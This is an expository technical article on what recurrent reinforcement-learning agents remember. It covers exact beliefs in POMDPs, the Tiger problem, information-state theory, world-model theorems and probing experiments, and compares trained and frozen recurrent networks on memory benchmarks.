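# What recurrent agents remember: from memory performance to memory content

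## Recurrent agents, hidden states and exact beliefs

A recurrent agent is a decision-making program whose neural network carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from one step to the next. At each step, the network combines the old vector with the agent's latest observation to produce a new vector, which the agent uses to choose its action. Such agents are useful for tasks where the current observation alone is a poor guide to action. Training adjusts the network to increase the agent's reward, and the contents of the hidden state are a by-product. Nobody specifies in advance what the numbers should represent, so an agent can become very good at these tasks while its designers have little idea what the hidden state contains.

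*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes the Tiger problem, a task small enough to work through by hand. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and produces a sound from the left or the right that matches the tiger's side with probability 0.85. The tiger stays where it is until the agent opens a door, and then the task restarts with the tiger behind either door at random.

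One sound is not enough evidence to justify opening a door (the arithmetic is below), so the agent has to carry something over from each sound to the next. That could be the whole list of sounds, a running count of "lefts" minus "rights", or a probability. Any of these would support the same choices. A trained network might hold one of them in some scrambled form, or a cruder summary that still earns a reasonably good reward.

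### Partially observable tasks

The Tiger problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP: a decision problem in which the agent receives observations but does not see the full state of the environment. Its parts are a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$ and a set of observations $o$, together with

- a transition rule $T(s'|s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
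- an observation rule $O(o|s')$, the probability of observing $o$ in the new state;
- a reward $R(s,a)$ and a probability distribution over starting states.

"Markov" refers to the states. Once the current state and action are fixed, earlier events make no difference to what happens next. The observations have no such property, and that is why memory matters. (Kaelbling and colleagues also let the observation depend on the action. The Tiger problem needs this, because a sound is informative only after listening. The formulas here leave it out to stay readable.)

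A history is everything the agent has observed and done so far in an episode. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, write it as $\eta_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every history. The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step:

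$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \ldots$$

With $\gamma = 0.98$, a reward of 4 that lies fifty steps ahead counts as about 1.46 now. A value function gives the expected return from a given point onward. The one that matters most below is the Q-function, $Q(\eta, a)$, which gives the highest expected return still available after history $\eta$ if the agent takes action $a$ next. An agent with the exact Q-function could act optimally by always picking the action with the largest value.

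Histories grow with every round, and ten rounds of listening already allow 1,024 different sequences of sounds. In all but the smallest tasks, a program cannot keep a separate entry for each sequence, so it needs a summary of the history.

### Two summaries of the same history

A recurrent network computes one kind of summary. Its hidden state follows the rule

$$h_t = u(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

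where the function $u$ depends on the network's learned weights. A second learned function turns $h_t$ into an action or into estimated Q-values. The vector has the same length at step 5 and at step 5,000, so the network cannot simply store the history and must compress it.

Probability theory supplies another summary. The belief $b_t$ is the exact probability distribution over the environment's states given the history, $b_t(s) = p(s|\eta_t)$. When the agent takes action $a$ and then observes $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

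$$b'(s') \propto O(o|s') \sum_s T(s'|s,a)\, b(s)$$

The sum computes the prediction by moving probability from old states to new ones according to the transition rule. The factor in front corrects this prediction by giving more weight to states in which the observation was likely. Dividing by the total then makes the entries add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the two operations with a row of four cells. The goal is the third cell, and the other three look identical. A step east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the agent west, and a step into a wall leaves it in place. The agent starts in one of the three ordinary cells with equal probability, steps east and does not see the goal. The prediction gives probabilities of 0.067 for the first cell, 0.3 for the second, 0.333 for the goal and 0.3 for the fourth. The observation rules out the goal, and rescaling leaves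 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After the agent steps east again and still does not see the goal, the belief is 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. Although every cell it has seen looks the same, the agent now has good grounds to expect that it is at the eastern end.

The belief update, $b_t = f(b_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, has the same form as the hidden-state update. Each uses only the previous summary, the last action and the new observation. Lambrechts and colleagues start from this parallel when they ask whether a network trained on reward ends up reproducing the belief. The parallel makes this possible but does not guarantee it. The environment's probabilities determine $f$, whereas $u$ is learned in training. The entries of $h$ also come without labels, unlike those of $b$, which have meanings from the start.

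### The Tiger problem in numbers

Let $b$ be the probability that the tiger is on the left, 0.5 at the start. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing and only the correction matters. After one "left",

$$b = \frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85$$

After a second "left", the same formula with 0.85 as the starting value gives $0.7225 / 0.745$, or about 0.97. If the second sound is "right" instead, both sides get the same weight, $0.85 \times 0.15$, and the belief returns to 0.5.

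The pattern is easier to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of $b/(1-b)$. On this scale each "left" adds $\ln(0.85/0.15)$, about 1.73, and each "right" subtracts the same amount. The belief therefore depends only on the number of "lefts" minus the number of "rights", not on the order of the sounds or their total number.

| Sounds heard | Log-odds | Belief in "left" | Expected immediate reward for opening the right-hand door |
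| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| left | 1.73 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| left, left | 3.47 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| left, right | 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| left, left, right | 1.73 | 0.85 | −6.5 |

After one sound the agent would probably be right about the tiger, but opening a door would still have a negative expected reward, because the penalty for a mistake is ten times the reward for a success. For the version of the task that continues indefinitely, Kaelbling and colleagues computed the optimal policy, which is to listen until one side is two sounds ahead and then open the other door. When they lowered the accuracy of listening to 0.65, the required lead rose to five. Each sound then shifts the log-odds by only about 0.62, so a lead of five brings the belief to roughly 0.96, close to its value after a lead of two at the original accuracy.

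### Why the belief is enough

Here, a statistic is any function of the history. It is sufficient if it keeps everything the task requires, and minimal if it also keeps nothing else.

The belief is sufficient for acting optimally. Two different histories can lead to the same belief $b$, as "left" and "left, left, right" do in the Tiger problem. For any next action $a$, the expected reward is then $\sum_s b(s) R(s,a)$ after either history. The probability of each possible next observation also depends only on $b$ and $a$, and whichever observation arrives, the updated belief is the same in both cases. The same argument applies at every later step, so no plan can achieve a higher expected reward after one history than after the other. An agent that knows $b$ would therefore do no worse if it forgot which history had occurred.

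Kaelbling and colleagues express the result by recasting the partially observable task as an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are beliefs. An optimal policy for that process, combined with correct belief updating, is optimal for the original task. The Q-function $Q(\eta, a)$ then depends on $\eta$ only through the belief.

Simpler summaries, such as the most probable state, can fail. The tiger is probably on the left after one "left" observation and after two, but the best action is to listen after one and to open the right-hand door after two. An agent therefore has to keep some record of how uncertain its situation is.

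The belief is sufficient for choosing good actions, but other memories can work too, and some are smaller. Lambrechts and colleagues added drifting variables to some of their test tasks. These variables did not affect reward, and the agent received only noisy readings of them. The exact belief must track them because they are part of the state, but a good policy can ignore them. An agent can also solve the Tiger problem without storing probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues converted its optimal policy into a plan graph, a diagram in which each node specifies an action and the sound heard determines the next node. If the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door at the start, five nodes are enough, one for each difference between the counts of "left" and "right" sounds, from two more "rights" to two more "lefts". The agent only has to remember its current node, not the figure 0.85.

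### Why agents seldom have the belief

To compute a belief, a program needs the transition rule, the observation rule and the starting distribution. The designer of the Tiger problem specified all three, but an agent that learns from experience has only its observations and rewards. The classical theory did not address this second case. In *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman present the POMDP approach as a method from operations research that takes a complete model of the environment as given.

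The number of states is a further obstacle. In a task with finitely many states, each entry of the new belief is a sum over all the old states, so the computation per step can grow with the square of their number. The Atari 2600, whose games researchers often use as test tasks, has only 128 bytes of memory, but these allow $2^{1024}$ configurations. Any one game reaches only a tiny share of them. Where positions or speeds are continuous, the sum becomes an integral that usually has no exact solution. In such cases, Lambrechts and colleagues used particle filtering, which approximates the distribution with a large sample of possible states. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* goes further with a sampling method that needs no explicit probabilities, but the method still requires a simulator of the environment.

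An agent with a correct belief still has to plan its actions. A conditional plan for the Tiger problem specifies a first action and then a further action for each sound that might follow. There are 3 such plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Exact methods discard most of them early, but the growth in the number of plans still limits these methods to small problems.

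### Learning what to remember from reward

The alternative is to give the agent memory and let reward shape it. The simplest form is a fixed window of recent observations, which is useless when the relevant event lies further back. Recurrent networks have no such limit in principle, and researchers were combining them with reinforcement learning well before 2001, but the combination trained badly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001), Bakker attributed this to the difficulty of linking a piece of information to the much later moment when it becomes relevant. Training sends error signals backward through the intervening steps, and the signals tend to vanish or explode when there are many steps.

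Bakker's remedy was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which others had developed for learning from labelled sequences. Its cells can hold a value unchanged over many steps, and its gates learn when to write to a cell, read from it and clear it. He tested it on a T-shaped maze. At the start of the corridor, the agent sees a sign showing whether the goal is north or south of the far junction. Every position inside the corridor then looks the same, so the agent must remember this one bit of information until it reaches the junction. The correct turn earns a reward of 4 and the wrong one a reward of -0.1.

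He varied that length from 5 to 70 steps, with ten training runs at each setting, and counted a run as a success if the agent learned to turn correctly more than 80% of the time. The LSTM agents succeeded in every run up to length 50, and their success rate fell gradually beyond that. An older type of recurrent network and a table-based learner with a single memory bit it could switch on and off both failed at much shorter lengths. The task required only one bit of memory, so the table-based learner had enough storage but did not learn what to put there.

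A harder test required the agent to balance a pole on a cart without observing any velocities. In half the episodes the effects of the two controls were swapped, and a signal showed during the first 50 steps only whether this was the case. Two of ten LSTM agents learned to balance the pole indefinitely under both arrangements, after 6.25 million steps of training on average. The other eight kept it balanced for hundreds or thousands of steps. The older network never learned to keep it balanced after the signal disappeared.

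Bakker's agents estimated the value of actions directly, without first building a model of the environment. His reason was that a system trained this way may work out hidden facts only as far as they help it obtain reward, which avoids unnecessary work. This was a conjecture about what the network would store, but his experiments measured how well it performed.

*Recurrent policy gradients* (2010) trained recurrent networks by adjusting the policy directly instead of a value estimate, and reported better results than other methods on the T-maze and a pole-balancing task. Later work moved to large image-based tasks. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) started from the Deep Q-Network, which had learned to play Atari games from the last four screens. They replaced one of its layers with an LSTM and fed it one screen at a time. A single screen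 of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is heading. They made the task harder by blanking each screen with probability 0.5, and the recurrent agent still played well.

Recurrence was not clearly better in their results. A non-recurrent network that received the last ten screens at once had access to the same history, and Hausknecht and Stone call the recurrent version a viable alternative to it. They tested both on nine standard games and found statistically significant differences in only two. The recurrent agent did better on Frostbite (2,875 against 519) and worse on Beam Rider (3,269 against 6,923). When they trained both kinds of agent on intact screens and tested them on flickering ones, both lost points, but the recurrent agent lost fewer.

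In an early attempt to look inside a recurrent agent, they also searched for the screen sequences that most strongly activated individual LSTM units. They found units that responded to the player missing the ball and to the ball bouncing off a paddle or the walls. A single screen cannot show a bounce, so these units must have used information from earlier screens. This kind of search cannot show whether the agent's choices depended on these units.

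### Performance, encoding and use

Claims about an agent's memory can be about how well the agent performs, what its hidden state encodes, or what information the agent uses. Evidence for one kind of claim is often weak evidence for the others.

Performance here means the return. Suppose a Tiger agent remembers only the most recent sound and opens a door as soon as two sounds in a row agree. It stores no count or probability. On average it earns about 2.3 per round, compared with 4.0 for the optimal policy and −45 for an agent that opens a door at random. In roughly three rounds out of four, the first two sounds agree and the agent does exactly what the optimal agent does. Someone who saw only its positive score, or only those rounds, could easily conclude wrongly that it holds a belief.

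Information is encoded if it can be read from the hidden state. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a separate model trained to predict a chosen fact from the hidden state. A network can encode far more than its task requires. Lambrechts and colleagues trained a gated recurrent unit, a relative of the LSTM, on a T-maze with four irrelevant drifting variables. They measured how much information, in bits, the hidden state carried about each part of the belief. The share about the irrelevant variables shrank during training, as Bakker's conjecture would suggest, but it stayed larger than the share about the maze, partly because four drifting variables contain much more information.

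An agent uses information if changing that information changes what the agent does. Suppose that a Tiger agent's hidden state encodes both the total number of sounds so far and the lead, meaning which side has produced more sounds and by how many. Even if a probe could recover both numbers and the agent earned the maximum return, this would not show that the agent uses the total. To test that, an experimenter would need to change the total in the hidden state without changing the lead, then check whether the agent still opens the same door at the same moment.

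## What good performance implies about memory in theory

A Tiger agent that earns the maximum return could be storing the probability that the tiger is on the left, the log-odds, the difference between the two counts of sounds, or the full list of sounds. All four support the same choices, so the return doesn't show which one the agent stores. A high return can only rule out memories that are identical in two situations that call for different actions.

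### Many memories for one policy

The same ambiguity affects every recurrent agent. Suppose an agent updates its hidden state by $h_t = u(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, and let $g$ be any reversible function on vectors. Another agent can carry $k_t = g(h_t)$ instead, using the rule

$$k_t = g\big(u(g^{-1}(k_{t-1}), a_{t-1}, o_t)\big)$$

and applying $g^{-1}$ before it chooses an action. The two agents act identically after every history, although their vectors may look nothing alike. For this reason, a claim about the content of a memory has to be about what someone could recover from the vector as a whole.

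Even the recoverable content can differ between two agents that both perform well. Geiger, Eloy and Wyart (2021), in *How Memory Architecture Affects Learning in a Simple POMDP*, studied an agent that repeatedly chooses between two arms. One arm wins more often than it loses, the other does the reverse, and the agent does not know which is which. In one design the agent has $M$ memory states to use freely, and a good policy uses them as levels of confidence. The agent keeps playing the same arm, moves up a level after a win and down after a loss, and switches arms if it loses at the lowest level. With eight levels and a better arm that wins 60% of the time, their formula gives a long-run error rate of about 0.2%, no matter how the levels are numbered.

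In the other design, the agent sees only its last $m$ choices and their results. Geiger and colleagues found a policy that records confidence in the pattern of the agent's own choices. The agent usually repeats whatever it did $m$ steps ago, so a pattern such as AAAB keeps cycling through the window. The agent moves to a neighbouring pattern only when every result in the window favours the same arm. The error rate shrinks exponentially in $2^m$ if a conjecture about the ordering of such patterns holds. Both agents almost always choose the better arm, so nobody could infer from performance alone that one stores a confidence level and the other a repeating pattern of choices.

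Starting from random policies, the agents with unrestricted memory learned very poor policies, and those with the fixed window did much better. Having enough storage did not guarantee that an agent would learn to use it, as with the table-based learner in Bakker's T-maze.

### Information states

What would a memory have to contain for an agent to plan with it as well as with the full history? Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, give two conditions. A summary $z_t$ of the history is an information state if, for every history $\eta_t$ and every action $a$,

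- it gives the same expected reward as the history: $E[r_t | \eta_t, a] = E[r_t | z_t, a]$;
- it predicts its own next value as well as the history does: $p(z_{t+1} | \eta_t, a) = p(z_{t+1} | z_t, a)$.

The proof that these conditions are enough works backward from the end of the episode. At the last step, only the immediate reward matters, and $z_t$ gives it correctly. One step earlier, the value of an action is its expected reward plus the expected value of the next summary. $z_t$ determines the first term by the reward condition and the second by the self-prediction condition. Repeating this argument back to the first step shows that Q-values computed from $z_t$ equal those computed from the whole history.

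The exact belief meets both conditions, as do the log-odds in the Tiger problem and, trivially, the complete history. Many memories besides the belief are therefore adequate under this definition.

Subramanian and colleagues also give two conditions that can replace self-prediction and are easier to check. The summary must be updatable from its old value, the action and the new observation, and it must predict the next observation. Together, these conditions are stronger than self-prediction. In the paper's example, the state has two components that evolve independently, and only one affects reward. That component alone is an information state, but it cannot predict the next observation, which includes the other component. Training a memory to predict observations can therefore force it to keep information irrelevant to reward, such as the drifting variables that Lambrechts and colleagues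 added to their tasks.

A learned memory will rarely meet such conditions exactly. The main theorem of Subramanian and colleagues shows that if a memory meets them approximately, a policy planned on it loses at most a bounded amount of reward compared with the best policy that uses the full history. The converse does not hold. An agent can act optimally with a memory that is not an information state, because the conditions cover every history and every action, including those that a good agent avoids. For example, the five-node plan graph for the Tiger problem has no node for a lead of three sounds, because an agent that follows it opens a door at a lead of two. An information state must distinguish the two leads, because the expected reward for opening the correct door rises from 6.7 at a lead of two to 9.4 at a lead of three.

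### One bit for acting, more for predicting value

The T-maze shows that the training objective also affects what the memory must hold. To act optimally in Bakker's version, an agent has to remember only the direction on the sign. It does not need to know how far it has walked, because the junction looks different from the corridor.

Now suppose that training also requires the network to predict the discounted return. With a reward of 4 for the correct turn and a discount factor of 0.98, the value of being $d$ steps from the reward is $4 \times 0.98^d$, or about 2.67 at twenty steps and 3.92 at one. The current observation is identical at every point in the corridor, so the network can only produce these values if its hidden state keeps track of the distance. A network that predicted the wrong values could still choose correctly if it ranked the actions in the right order, but training would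 continue to penalise the errors.

Methods that adjust the policy directly, as in *Recurrent policy gradients*, create no such pressure unless the same memory also feeds a value estimate. If a probe recovers the distance to the goal from a value-trained agent's memory, the distance may be there only because the loss function required it, and the agent need not use it to decide at the junction.

### World models in general agents

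Conant and Ashby's "good regulator theorem" (1970) is often quoted as proof that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the theorem shows much less: under strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy of its environment must have a deterministic policy. A policy can be deterministic without modelling the environment, for example by taking the same action in every state.

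Their own theorem assumes an agent that can pursue many goals. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and each can be reached from every other. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable. From the agent's choices alone one can then estimate the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

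$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with $P = 0.5$ and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is 0.24 at a depth of 11 sub-goals and 0.07 at a depth of 101.

The method gives the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways. A competent agent will tend to choose the way that is more likely to work, so its first move gives information about the underlying probabilities. Varying the two options over many such goals narrows the estimate. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, even though every agent they trained failed completely on some goals and so violated the theorem's assumption.

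Both the breadth and the length of the goals matter. If an agent is optimal only at goals it must reach on the next step, its policy provably reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. The theorem also assumes far more than a high return on one fixed task.

Richens and colleagues note that their proof covers only fully observed environments and that it shows the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. In a fully observed environment, the agent may not need memory, because its fixed weights can store what it knows about the transitions. Richens and colleagues leave open what an equally flexible agent would have to work out about hidden variables.

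### Hidden domains that demand different actions

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka et al., 2026) addresses part of that open question. In its setting, each episode takes place in one of several domains, which differ in how actions change the state. The agent sees the state and its goal but not the domain. Its memory $M_t$ can be any function of the history, and the agent chooses actions using only $M_t$ and the goal.

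Suppose that two domains share a bottleneck, a state that near-optimal policies pass through in both. They reach it at step $t_1$ in one domain and $t_2$ in the other, each time with probability at least $\rho$. Suppose also that the good actions at the bottleneck in one domain have no overlap with the good actions in the other, and that any other choice lowers the value by at least $\Delta$. If the agent's expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in both domains, and $\varepsilon$ is small enough for these conditions to apply, then the distributions of its memory at the bottleneck satisfy

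$$\text{TV} \geq 1 - e_1 - e_2, \qquad e_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_i}\,\Delta}$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

The proof first bounds how often the agent errs at the bottleneck. A wrong action there in domain $i$ adds at least $\gamma^{t_i}\Delta$ to the loss, and the agent reaches the bottleneck with probability at least $\rho$, so an agent whose total loss is at most $\varepsilon$ chooses wrongly there with probability at most $e_i$. Now let $F(m)$ be the probability that the agent, with memory $m$, picks an action that is good in domain 1. Averaged over the memories that occur in domain 1, $F$ is at least $1 - e_1$. The same actions are mistakes in domain 2, so the average of $F$ there is at most $e_2$.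 $F$ is the same function in both domains because the agent's only information about the domain is its memory. The two averages differ by at least $1 - e_1 - e_2$, so the distributions of memories in the two domains must differ by at least that much.

If the agent always reaches a bottleneck at step 1 in both domains, with a discount factor of 0.9, a value gap of 0.5 and a loss of 0.045, each error term is $0.045/(0.9 \times 0.5) = 0.1$, so the distance is at least 0.8. If both domains are equally likely, an ideal observer could then name the domain correctly at least 90% of the time from one memory vector at the bottleneck. The guarantee is weaker when the agent reaches the bottleneck later, because discounting makes later mistakes add less to the loss. At step 10 the lower bound on the distance is about 0.48, and from step 17 on it is zero.

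This is a stronger kind of statement than the sufficiency of the belief, since it holds for any memory, whether or not the agent does anything like Bayesian updating. But it is also narrow. One bit that separates the two domains would satisfy it, and domains with different dynamics may share the same memory if they don't call for different actions.

The condition on the agent's loss is also demanding, because the theorem compares the agent with the best policy for each domain, which in effect knows the domain from the start. The comparison is fair if the agent can identify the domain before the bottleneck while losing little reward, as with a sign early in a corridor. An agent that has to give up reward for this information, as in the Tiger problem, may lose too much to meet the condition even if it acts as well as possible without being told the domain.

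### From values to a model of the dynamics

The separation theorem does not imply that a domain's transition probabilities can be read from the memory. To get that result, Yamin and colleagues add an assumption called value sufficiency. They introduce probe goals whose values amount to one-step predictions, such as the probability that an action leads to a certain set of states. A memory is value-sufficient if some function of it gives the optimal values of all these probe goals to within $\varepsilon_{\text{val}}$, for every action and after every reachable history.

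Two histories that produce the same memory must then have nearly the same transition probabilities, since the function has the same value for both and is nearly right each time. A decoder can therefore use one representative history for each memory value and return the transition probabilities after that history. Its error is at most $2(\varepsilon_{\text{val}} + \varepsilon_{\text{span}})$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{span}}$ measures how closely the probe goals approximate the full set of tests of interest. With errors of 0.02 and 0.01, the decoder would be off by at most 0.06 on any test.

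The result follows mostly from the assumption, since a memory that can already be used to predict where any action will lead contains the local dynamics almost by definition. A high return on the agent's actual goals does not establish value sufficiency. The proof also shows only that a decoder exists, and the agent itself may not contain anything like it.

### The ForkWorld test

Yamin and colleagues tried out both theorems in ForkWorld, a small grid where a corridor forks into one arm going up and one going down. The agent knows which end it should reach. In half the episodes the "up" and "down" actions are swapped, and the agent can find out whether they are only by trying one of them in an arm. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the correct end and a penalty of 0.01 for each step. They trained six kinds of agent for 5,000 episodes each, with eight random seeds per kind.

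They then fitted a linear probe to predict the domain from the agent's internal vector at the fork. They also fitted a small neural network, the transition decoder, to predict the next cell from that vector and the chosen action. The decoder's baseline always guesses the most common next cell.

| Agent | Success rate | Domain probe, later visits | Decoder error at the fork | Baseline error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
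| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Window of three observations, with actions | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent, sees states | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent, sees states and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| No memory, told the domain | 1.00 | not reported | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Recurrent, told the domain | 0.78 | not reported | 0.00 | 0.52 |

On the first visit to the fork, the probe scored 0.48 for all four agents that had not been told the domain. This is chance level, because nothing in the corridor distinguishes the domains. After an agent had entered an arm and come back, the probe was nearly perfect for every agent with memory and still at chance for the one without.

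The recurrent agents reached the right end only 75% to 78% of the time, although the probe could read the domain from their hidden states with 97% to 100% accuracy. Missing information cannot fully explain the failures, since the recurrent agent that was told the domain also succeeded only 78% of the time. The probe's data may also leave out some failures, because an agent that enters the wrong arm and stays there never returns to the fork. Agents with lower decoder error were also not always more successful. Among the agents that had to infer the domain, the one with the three-observation window succeeded most often, but it had the highest decoder error of the agents with memory.

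The results also come from fewer distinct cases than they seem to. The environment is deterministic, and so were the agents during testing. Each trained agent therefore either always or never succeeds with a given combination of goal and domain, and a rate of 0.75 means 24 successes out of 32 such cases. The 200 test episodes that Yamin and colleagues ran per combination should also all follow the same path. If so, the probe was tested on copies of vectors it had been trained on. Its results show that the hidden states differed between domains, which is what the theorem is about, but they are little evidence of how well the same readout would work in situations the agent had not met.

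The theorem fits the experiment only loosely in another respect. A policy that knows the domain passes the fork once and never returns, so the theorem's bottleneck is the first visit. The memories cannot differ between domains at that point, so no agent without the label can meet the theorem's condition on loss. A wrong first move lowers the return by only about 0.04, but the theorem requires a smaller loss than an agent unsure of the domain can achieve. Only the last step of the proof applies to later visits. By that step, if an agent reliably picks the right action in both domains, its memories must differ between them, however much return it has already lost. The transition decoder cannot avoid some error, because no memory can hold the answer on a first visit.

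### A linear memory that reproduces the belief

Two accounts from 2026 are more specific about what a hidden state might be. One concerns linear recurrent networks, in which the new hidden state is a matrix times the old one plus a term that depends on the latest input. These networks train quickly and do well on tasks that require memory. Their success on these tasks is puzzling if good memories resemble beliefs, because Bayes' rule is not linear.

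Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, look at the belief on a logarithmic scale. Let $w_t$ be a vector of logits, one per state, which turns into the belief when one exponentiates the entries and rescales them to add up to 1. Bayes' rule becomes

$$w_t = \log\big(T \exp(w_{t-1})\big) + \log O(o_t|\cdot)$$

where $T$ is the matrix of transition probabilities for the last action. The only nonlinear part is the first term, in which $T$ mixes probabilities from different states before the logarithm is taken. If each state leads to exactly one state and no two states lead to the same one, $T$ only reorders the entries. Taking logarithms before or after the reordering gives the same result, so the term simplifies to $T w_{t-1}$. The update is then linear and reproduces the belief exactly, with one number per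 state.

Listening in the Tiger problem is a simple example. The tiger doesn't move, so $T$ leaves the vector unchanged, and each sound adds $\ln 0.85$ to one entry and $\ln 0.15$ to the other. The difference between the entries is the log-odds. The exact result holds only until the end of a round, because opening a door puts the tiger behind a random door.

For nearly deterministic environments, Zhao and colleagues construct a linear filter that gradually discounts old evidence. If irregular transitions occur with probability of order $\varepsilon$, the filter's most probable state is wrong with a long-run frequency of order $\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$, the same order as for exact Bayesian filtering. The proof assumes finitely many states, observations that eventually distinguish them, and a discounting rate matched to $\varepsilon$. This result is weaker than the deterministic one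 because it covers only the most probable state, which is not enough to act on in tasks like the Tiger problem.

They tested the filters in RingWorld, a game with 12 positions on a ring and noisy readings from four beacons. Each move has a 0.05 probability of overshooting and the same probability of slipping. Agents that received the exact logits learned slowly and erratically because the numbers kept drifting further below zero. Those that received the same logits converted into probabilities got the best returns in the experiment. Agents can therefore learn much better from one memory than from another with equivalent content.

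The proofs construct their filters from known transition and observation probabilities. They show that a linear network can represent a belief state under these conditions, but they don't establish whether networks trained on reward learn the same solution.

### Hidden states as value gradients

In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) start from what a controller needs to act. They study continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints, with costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise. In Pontryagin's minimum principle, a classical result on optimal control, each state along an optimal path has a co-state $\lambda$, which is the gradient of the value function. It measures how much the remaining cost would change with a small change in each component of the state.

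If the environment responds linearly to the control $u$ through a matrix $g(x)$, and the control itself has the quadratic cost $\tfrac{1}{2} u^\top R u$, the optimal control is

$$u = -R^{-1} g(x)^\top \lambda$$

The remaining cost matters only through $\lambda$. Leeftink and colleagues propose that the hidden state plays the role of this co-state. For a given action and observation, the co-state's equation of motion is affine (linear plus a constant), as are the updates of linear recurrent networks and related cells, but not those of LSTMs and gated recurrent units.

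Under full observability, the correspondence is exact only if the value function is differentiable, the control cost is quadratic, the control has no limits and the hidden state starts at the right value. Under partial observability, it is exact only for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. The co-state is then a fixed matrix times the best estimate of the state, so if that matrix is invertible, a memory that holds one also holds the other. For nonlinear systems with hidden variables, the argument relies on local linear approximations.

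Leeftink and colleagues also tested whether training on reward produces such memories. They trained six kinds of recurrent network to stabilise a nonlinear system from partial measurements, then tried to predict the optimal co-states from the hidden states with a linear model. Perfect memory of the true state would be enough to explain 87% of the variance along the optimal paths, so they credited a network with remembering more than the state only if it beat a benchmark of this kind. With reward alone, only S6, a selective state-space cell, clearly beat the benchmark, and the LSTM fell well short.

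With an added loss that pulled the hidden state toward the gradient of a separately trained value estimate, five of the six networks exceeded the benchmark. The gated recurrent unit, which lies outside the class of networks the theory describes, was highest at 95%. In this experiment, the training objective influenced what the memory encoded more than the form of the recurrence did.

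## What behaviour alone shows about memory

Researchers usually assess a trained agent's memory by its score on a memory benchmark, a set of tasks that an agent cannot solve from its current observation alone. They compare the returns of agents with different kinds of memory, ideally including an agent with none. In MemoryChain, one of the simplest tasks, the agent sees a single bit, then a run of blank observations, and then has to report the bit, earning a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. An agent without memory is right half the time, so an agent that is always right must have kept the bit through the delay. The score does not show where the agent kept the bit, what else it kept, or whether training had anything to do with it.

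### Memories that nobody trained

Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, tested how much of a benchmark score depends on training the recurrent network. They gave agents a recurrent network with random weights, froze it, and trained only the layers around it: a projection that feeds observations in, a "mixer" layer after each recurrent unit, and a readout that turns the result into actions or their values. They tested both gated recurrent units (GRUs) and linear recurrent units (LRUs), which have the kind of linear update that Zhao and colleagues analysed. Each agent with a frozen network had a fully trained counterpart.

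On MemoryChain, the trained LRU recalled the bit every time at delays of up to 512 steps, the frozen LRU at up to 256, and both the trained and frozen GRUs at up to 128.

The next test used six tasks from POPGym, a benchmark for partially observable problems, at three difficulty levels with ten training runs each. In Repeat First, the agent must keep naming the first value it saw. In Repeat Previous, it must name the value it saw a fixed number of steps ago. There are four possible values, so guessing gives a reward of about −0.5.

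| Task | Trained LRU | Frozen LRU | Trained GRU | Frozen GRU | No memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pole balancing without velocities, hard | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Repeat First, medium | −0.50 | −0.18 | 0.66 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| Repeat Previous, medium | 1.00 | 0.98 | −0.39 | −0.50 | −0.51 |
| Minesweeper, medium | −0.24 | −0.32 | −0.35 | −0.39 | −0.25 |
| HigherLower, medium | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
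| Mean of all 18 settings | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.39 | −0.01 |

On average, freezing did not lower the LRU's return, but it lowered the GRU's by about 11%. On Repeat Previous, the choice of unit mattered far more than training did.

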